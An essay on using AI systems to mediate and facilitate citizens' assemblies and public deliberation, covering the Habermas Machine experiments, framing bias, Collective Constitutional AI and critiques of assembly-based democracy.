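In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They could debate measures such as speed limits and home insulation, but the government had already set the target.

*Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) formalizes this. Each person has an "interrogative agenda", the set of issues she considers relevant to a decision, and the outcome depends on how the group merges these sets. If a group in the congested city kept only the issues that most members considered relevant, it would drop safe crossings before anyone had argued about them. If it kept every issue that any member raised, crossings would stay on the list, but the group might never get through it.

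One remedy is to let citizens choose the question. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations. A city could also let an assembly spend its first weekend rewriting the question it was given. Neither approach helps much if all the members rely on the same chatbot to decide what the question should be.

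### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are expensive, and a facilitator can only listen to so many people. To address these limits, researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

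Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to one another. Each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group voted again.

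In 75 groups, one extra participant acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for each winning statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. This is only modest evidence in the machine's favor, because the human mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements.

Groups agreed more after using the machine. The gap between the majority and the minority on an issue, which is 60 points in a group split 80 to 20, grew by about eight points on average. It didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. However, opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may explain the increase in agreement more than the AI system does.

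The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly left out the experts and the fact-finding, the parts of a normal assembly most likely to introduce a new way of seeing the issue. A language model drafted the project's candidate questions and people then vetted them, so AI had a part in both the question and the common answer.

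### Whether the mediator supplies the frame

Suppose five residents write to such a mediator about the bypass. Two want it, two oppose it and one is worried about a crossing. The mediator proposes the statement, "We want shorter delays, and any new road must respect the people who live near it." All five might endorse this, since nobody wants delays. By endorsing it, they would also accept delays as the main problem, although three of them may not have mentioned delays.

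The tests for bias would probably miss this. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and each statement on a line from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. They found that 96 percent of group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions, and they found no sign that a lean in the statements explained how people's views changed. But a statement can fall in the middle of that line and still define the problem in a way that no member had. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that common ground often involves "novel syntheses and framings" that go beyond adding up the original opinions.

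Good human mediators also reframe quarrels, and this is often how they end them. But different mediators would do it in different ways, while a single model used in many quarrels might reframe them all in much the same way.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the Habermas Machine's results can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or whether the system found wording that everyone could accept. He suggests the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in citizens' assemblies, as a way to help tell the two apart. Members rate 20 to 40 considerations, such as "children should be able to walk to school", and rank several policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are (C) and how similar their rankings are (P), both as correlations. The group's score is

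1 − 2 × the average of |C − P|

If members back the same policies (P = 1) for largely unrelated reasons (C = 0.2), the gap is 0.8 and the score is −0.6. Two people who disagree equally about the considerations and the policies (C = P = −0.5) have no gap and score a perfect 1. A high score therefore reflects shared reasoning rather than agreement. But because somebody writes the list of considerations beforehand, a group can score well without anyone noticing what the list omits.

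Researchers could test this more directly by counting the problems, causes and remedies in the members' opinions and checking whether the group statement includes any that no member had raised. They could do this now because the data from the original experiments are public.

Other critics object to the system's aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that choices about what to optimise already assume a view of what deliberation is for. The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues partly answers these objections by suggesting that a mediator could report both what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees. In the congested city, reporting that people disagree about whether the problem is delay or danger would be more useful than most compromises.

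### From five people to a thousand

The follow-up proposes extending mediation to 1,000 residents by dividing them into 100 tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

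A small minority's concerns could still be lost before the final statement. This could happen if residents are seated at random and each statement includes a concern only when at least two of the ten people, tables or clusters below it raised it.

| Residents who raise the concern | Table statements that include it | Cluster statements that include it | Chance that the final statement includes it |
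|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | About 26 of 100 | About 8 of 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 50 of 1,000 | About 9 of 100 | About 2 of 10 | About 66% |
| 30 of 1,000 | About 3 of 100 | Usually none | About 7% |

A model that reads all 1,000 opinions at once avoids this filter, but it may have another. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinions. On one question about tariffs, with 1,000 opinions, people who thought their view was in the minority were represented less well than others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also identified people who took a common side for an unusual reason, such as one who favoured tariffs because tariffs restart conversations about race. These people are the closest the study comes to holders of a minority frame, and the summaries represented them about 0.03 points less well. Both gaps are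 small, and a trained model rather than a person did the scoring, but the gaps are much larger than the one between randomly split groups, which was at most 0.002.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and delegates deliberation to AI representatives, on the grounds that people have too little time to read, write and come back. Flechtner's evidence is strongest against this kind of system. In 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the agents were about as polite and thorough in their arguments as people are. But they started with about a third of the variety of views found in human assemblies, and their scores for shared reasoning rose by 0.029 at best, compared with 0.099 for people. Assigning the agents different values, based on real survey answers, made them more varied than people but didn't reliably improve their reasoning. Flechtner used models from late 2025, so newer ones may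 do better. Even if an AI represented someone perfectly, though, that person would miss the discussion and learn nothing from the other side.

AI systems look more promising as assistants to people who are talking to one another. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 414 people met in discussion groups that had to pick the best of several candidates. An AI facilitator that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out the facts in the best candidate's favour. That is useful when one resident knows about the crossing and another about the buses. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), people who divided money between charities felt about as well heard with an AI facilitator as without one.

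An AI system can also influence a group without any official role. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that agents did so just by taking part, and that the resulting consensus may look the same from outside as one that people reached alone. AI may also discourage people from joining. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join deliberation if AI would facilitate it. If sceptics stay away, an assembly loses the people least likely to have learned about the issue from a chatbot.

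### Public input into the models

Deliberation could also happen earlier, when developers decide how a model should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a chatbot's rules. The group roughly matched the country in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to submit 1,127 proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution. They trained one model on it and another on a constitution written by Anthropic's staff. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

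The two documents overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in a standard test than the other model, but the two had similar political leanings and performed about equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. This changed how problems were framed, but the participants had voted on general rules and had not seen how the model would present any particular problem.

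The filter for broad support also removed rules that divided people, such as those on whether to put the common good before individual liberty. The model therefore got no public guidance on the questions where the choice of frame matters most. Anthropic decided how to use the results. It didn't replace its product with the experimental model, though it later added a principle from the exercise about disability rights to Claude's constitution.

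The Collective Intelligence Project calls exercises of this kind alignment assemblies. In one that it ran with OpenAI in 2023, 1,000 Americans discussed the risks of AI, and a major worry was overreliance on technology that people don't understand. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 people and brought together about 450 of them online to discuss scams and false information. The participants wanted platforms to take more responsibility for advertisements, and an anti-fraud law passed that summer required platforms to verify advertisers. The Taiwanese assembly had more effect than the American ones, probably because a government had asked for its advice and could turn it into law.

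No assembly has yet reviewed how a widely used chatbot defines public problems. One could do so fairly cheaply. Members would each write down what they think is wrong with their city's traffic, then read a few hundred of the chatbot's answers to the same question and tell the developer what was missing from them.

### Keeping several frames in use

Developers could design a chatbot to answer open public questions by giving two or three competing definitions of the problem before discussing remedies. This would make answers longer, and a driver who only wants to know when a traffic jam will clear doesn't need the extra definitions. This approach would make more sense for questions about what a city should do.

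AI systems could also speak for people who are missing from a meeting. *The Empty Chair* (2025) reports a trial of this at a three-day assembly of university students, where AI personas voiced absent perspectives in small-group sessions. The personas made those perspectives more concrete, but the paper warns against treating them as authentic. If a planning committee hears from an AI persona of a parent, it should treat that as a reason to contact an actual parent.

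Competition between suppliers offers limited protection, because models from different companies often have similar biases. A city would gain more from a system built on different material, such as fifty years of residents' letters, than from another commercial chatbot.

An assembly could also keep AI out of some stages. Members might write their own definitions of the problem on the first morning, then consult AI systems, and finally argue and vote without them. Writing first would preserve some of the variety that a group loses when everyone starts from the same AI answer. The rule should allow help with translation or spelling, because otherwise it would exclude people who struggle to write. Members would still be influenced by what they had learned from AI before the assembly.

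Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* makes the most ambitious proposal, which combines reporting duties and variety requirements with permanent citizens' assemblies. Lotteries would fill the seats, with guaranteed places for Indigenous communities, linguistic minorities and other groups that AI training data tends to underrepresent. The assemblies' mandates would bind regulators, subject to court review. The assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, and no new class of cultural AI application could launch until they had considered it. An assembly could, for example, decide whether the role of AI companions in people's lives suited the community and then set limits on it.

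Sahoo wants decisions made before launch because people whose values AI has already changed may see nothing to object to. The reasoning is sound, but this is no longer possible for chatbots that people already use. Waiting for approval would also delay useful products, and the framework has no record of working anywhere. Sahoo concedes that organised interests could capture an assembly, that asking a community to state its values could make them harder to change, and that a community might freely choose more AI influence. Under the framework, that choice would stand, but the means to reverse it would be kept. This fits deliberative control better than overruling people would.

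### AI tools for better public reasoning

The research organisation Forethought argues that AI could make societies much better at working out what is true and what to do. People could trace any claim to its origin in a few clicks, see how often a politician or newspaper had been right, and get a thorough briefing before an important decision. Reflection tools might help them understand their own values. Forethought expects early choices to matter a great deal, because how good people's tools are affects how well they recognise and choose good ones. It takes just as seriously the possibility that AI makes societies worse at this, including through early systems that people keep trusting after better ones appear.

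Most of these tools would catch falsehoods, but an accurate answer can still be too narrow. Tracing claims to their source could still help with frames. If a councillor could trace forty residents' letters about road capacity to one chatbot, she would stop counting them as forty separate judgments. Progress may also be uneven. Flechtner points out that developers have improved AI reasoning mostly where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check whether a safe crossing matters more than a quick journey.

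In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman used the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how trusted AI advisers might help governments. They could have shown leaders early how much damage an outbreak would do, identified regulations that were slowing down vaccines, and protected politicians from blame for unpopular but correct decisions. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as understanding, and that an opposition party could ask its adviser how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman added that people would have reason to doubt ChatGPT's advice on how to regulate OpenAI if it recommended rules that favour the company.

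Shulman's case for AI advisers is most convincing where the aim is already clear, as it was when millions of people needed a vaccine. A mayor who asked an AI adviser how to win re-election by cutting delays would get excellent advice about delays, but that advice might not cover whether delays were the right problem to work on.

### Postponing choices that cannot be undone

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose something similar for humanity. Once people had made themselves safe from catastrophe, they would put off irreversible choices, such as permanently fixing one set of values or settling other star systems, until they had thought and argued about what kind of future they wanted. Ord and MacAskill call this the long reflection. Ordinary life, science and politics would go on in the meantime.

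The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would need something like a world government, since a single country or company could otherwise go ahead alone. A body strong enough to stop everyone might also protect its own views from challenge. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem. He says a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a worse lock-in of values, and he calls this the lock-in paradox.

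It is also unclear who would do the reflecting. A discussion among philosophers would leave out most of humanity, while one among eight billion people would need summaries, probably written by AI systems. If a few similar systems wrote them, people could reflect for centuries and still see problems the same way they did at the start.

A long delay could take little from humanity's long-term future and still harm people alive now. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of it out of humanity's reach each year, so waiting 10,000 years would put one part in 500,000 out of reach. That is a small loss if the delay prevents a permanent mistake. But people who are ill now could die waiting for treatments that faster progress might have produced. Defenders of delay can reply that cures are not among the choices they want to postpone, though that line would be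 hard to draw for advanced AI.

The idea is easier to apply on a smaller scale. A city could repair its junctions this year and wait two years before deciding whether to build a motorway. It would fix the date of that decision now, so that the motorway isn't rejected by default through delay.

### Organised publics and power

*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that schemes combining lotteries, deliberation and AI treat politics as collecting opinions and reasoning towards agreement, as if democracy could do without struggles over power. In practice, people form their views in families, churches, unions and parties, and they compromise because they expect to deal with the same opponents again. An assembly that disbands after five weekends can't provide these lasting relationships.

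One of the essay's examples is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued over a new algorithm for about a decade before reaching a rough compromise that most of them could accept. Another is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare workers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition survived because its leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate their differences, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation.

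This criticism matters for how people see problems as well as for who holds power. A parents' association can keep a dangerous crossing in public view long after an assembly has ended and, like the Dutch parents, can put pressure on the council if it ignores a recommendation.

Unlike a lottery, organised groups tend to represent people with time, money and confidence, and some do great harm. The essay itself mentions the associations that helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI could make deliberation practical for far more people, many of whom presumably belong to no such group. It also acknowledges that summaries often underrepresent minorities.

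The two approaches can also work together. The Knight essay accepts that citizens' juries have a useful supporting role and that longer-lasting assemblies would do better than brief ones. It also suggests that something like the Habermas Machine might help different groups find common purpose.

France's climate assembly shows why assembly members may need their own organisation. President Macron had promised to pass on the assembly's proposals "without a filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. By then, some had founded an association to keep pressing for the assembly's recommendations.
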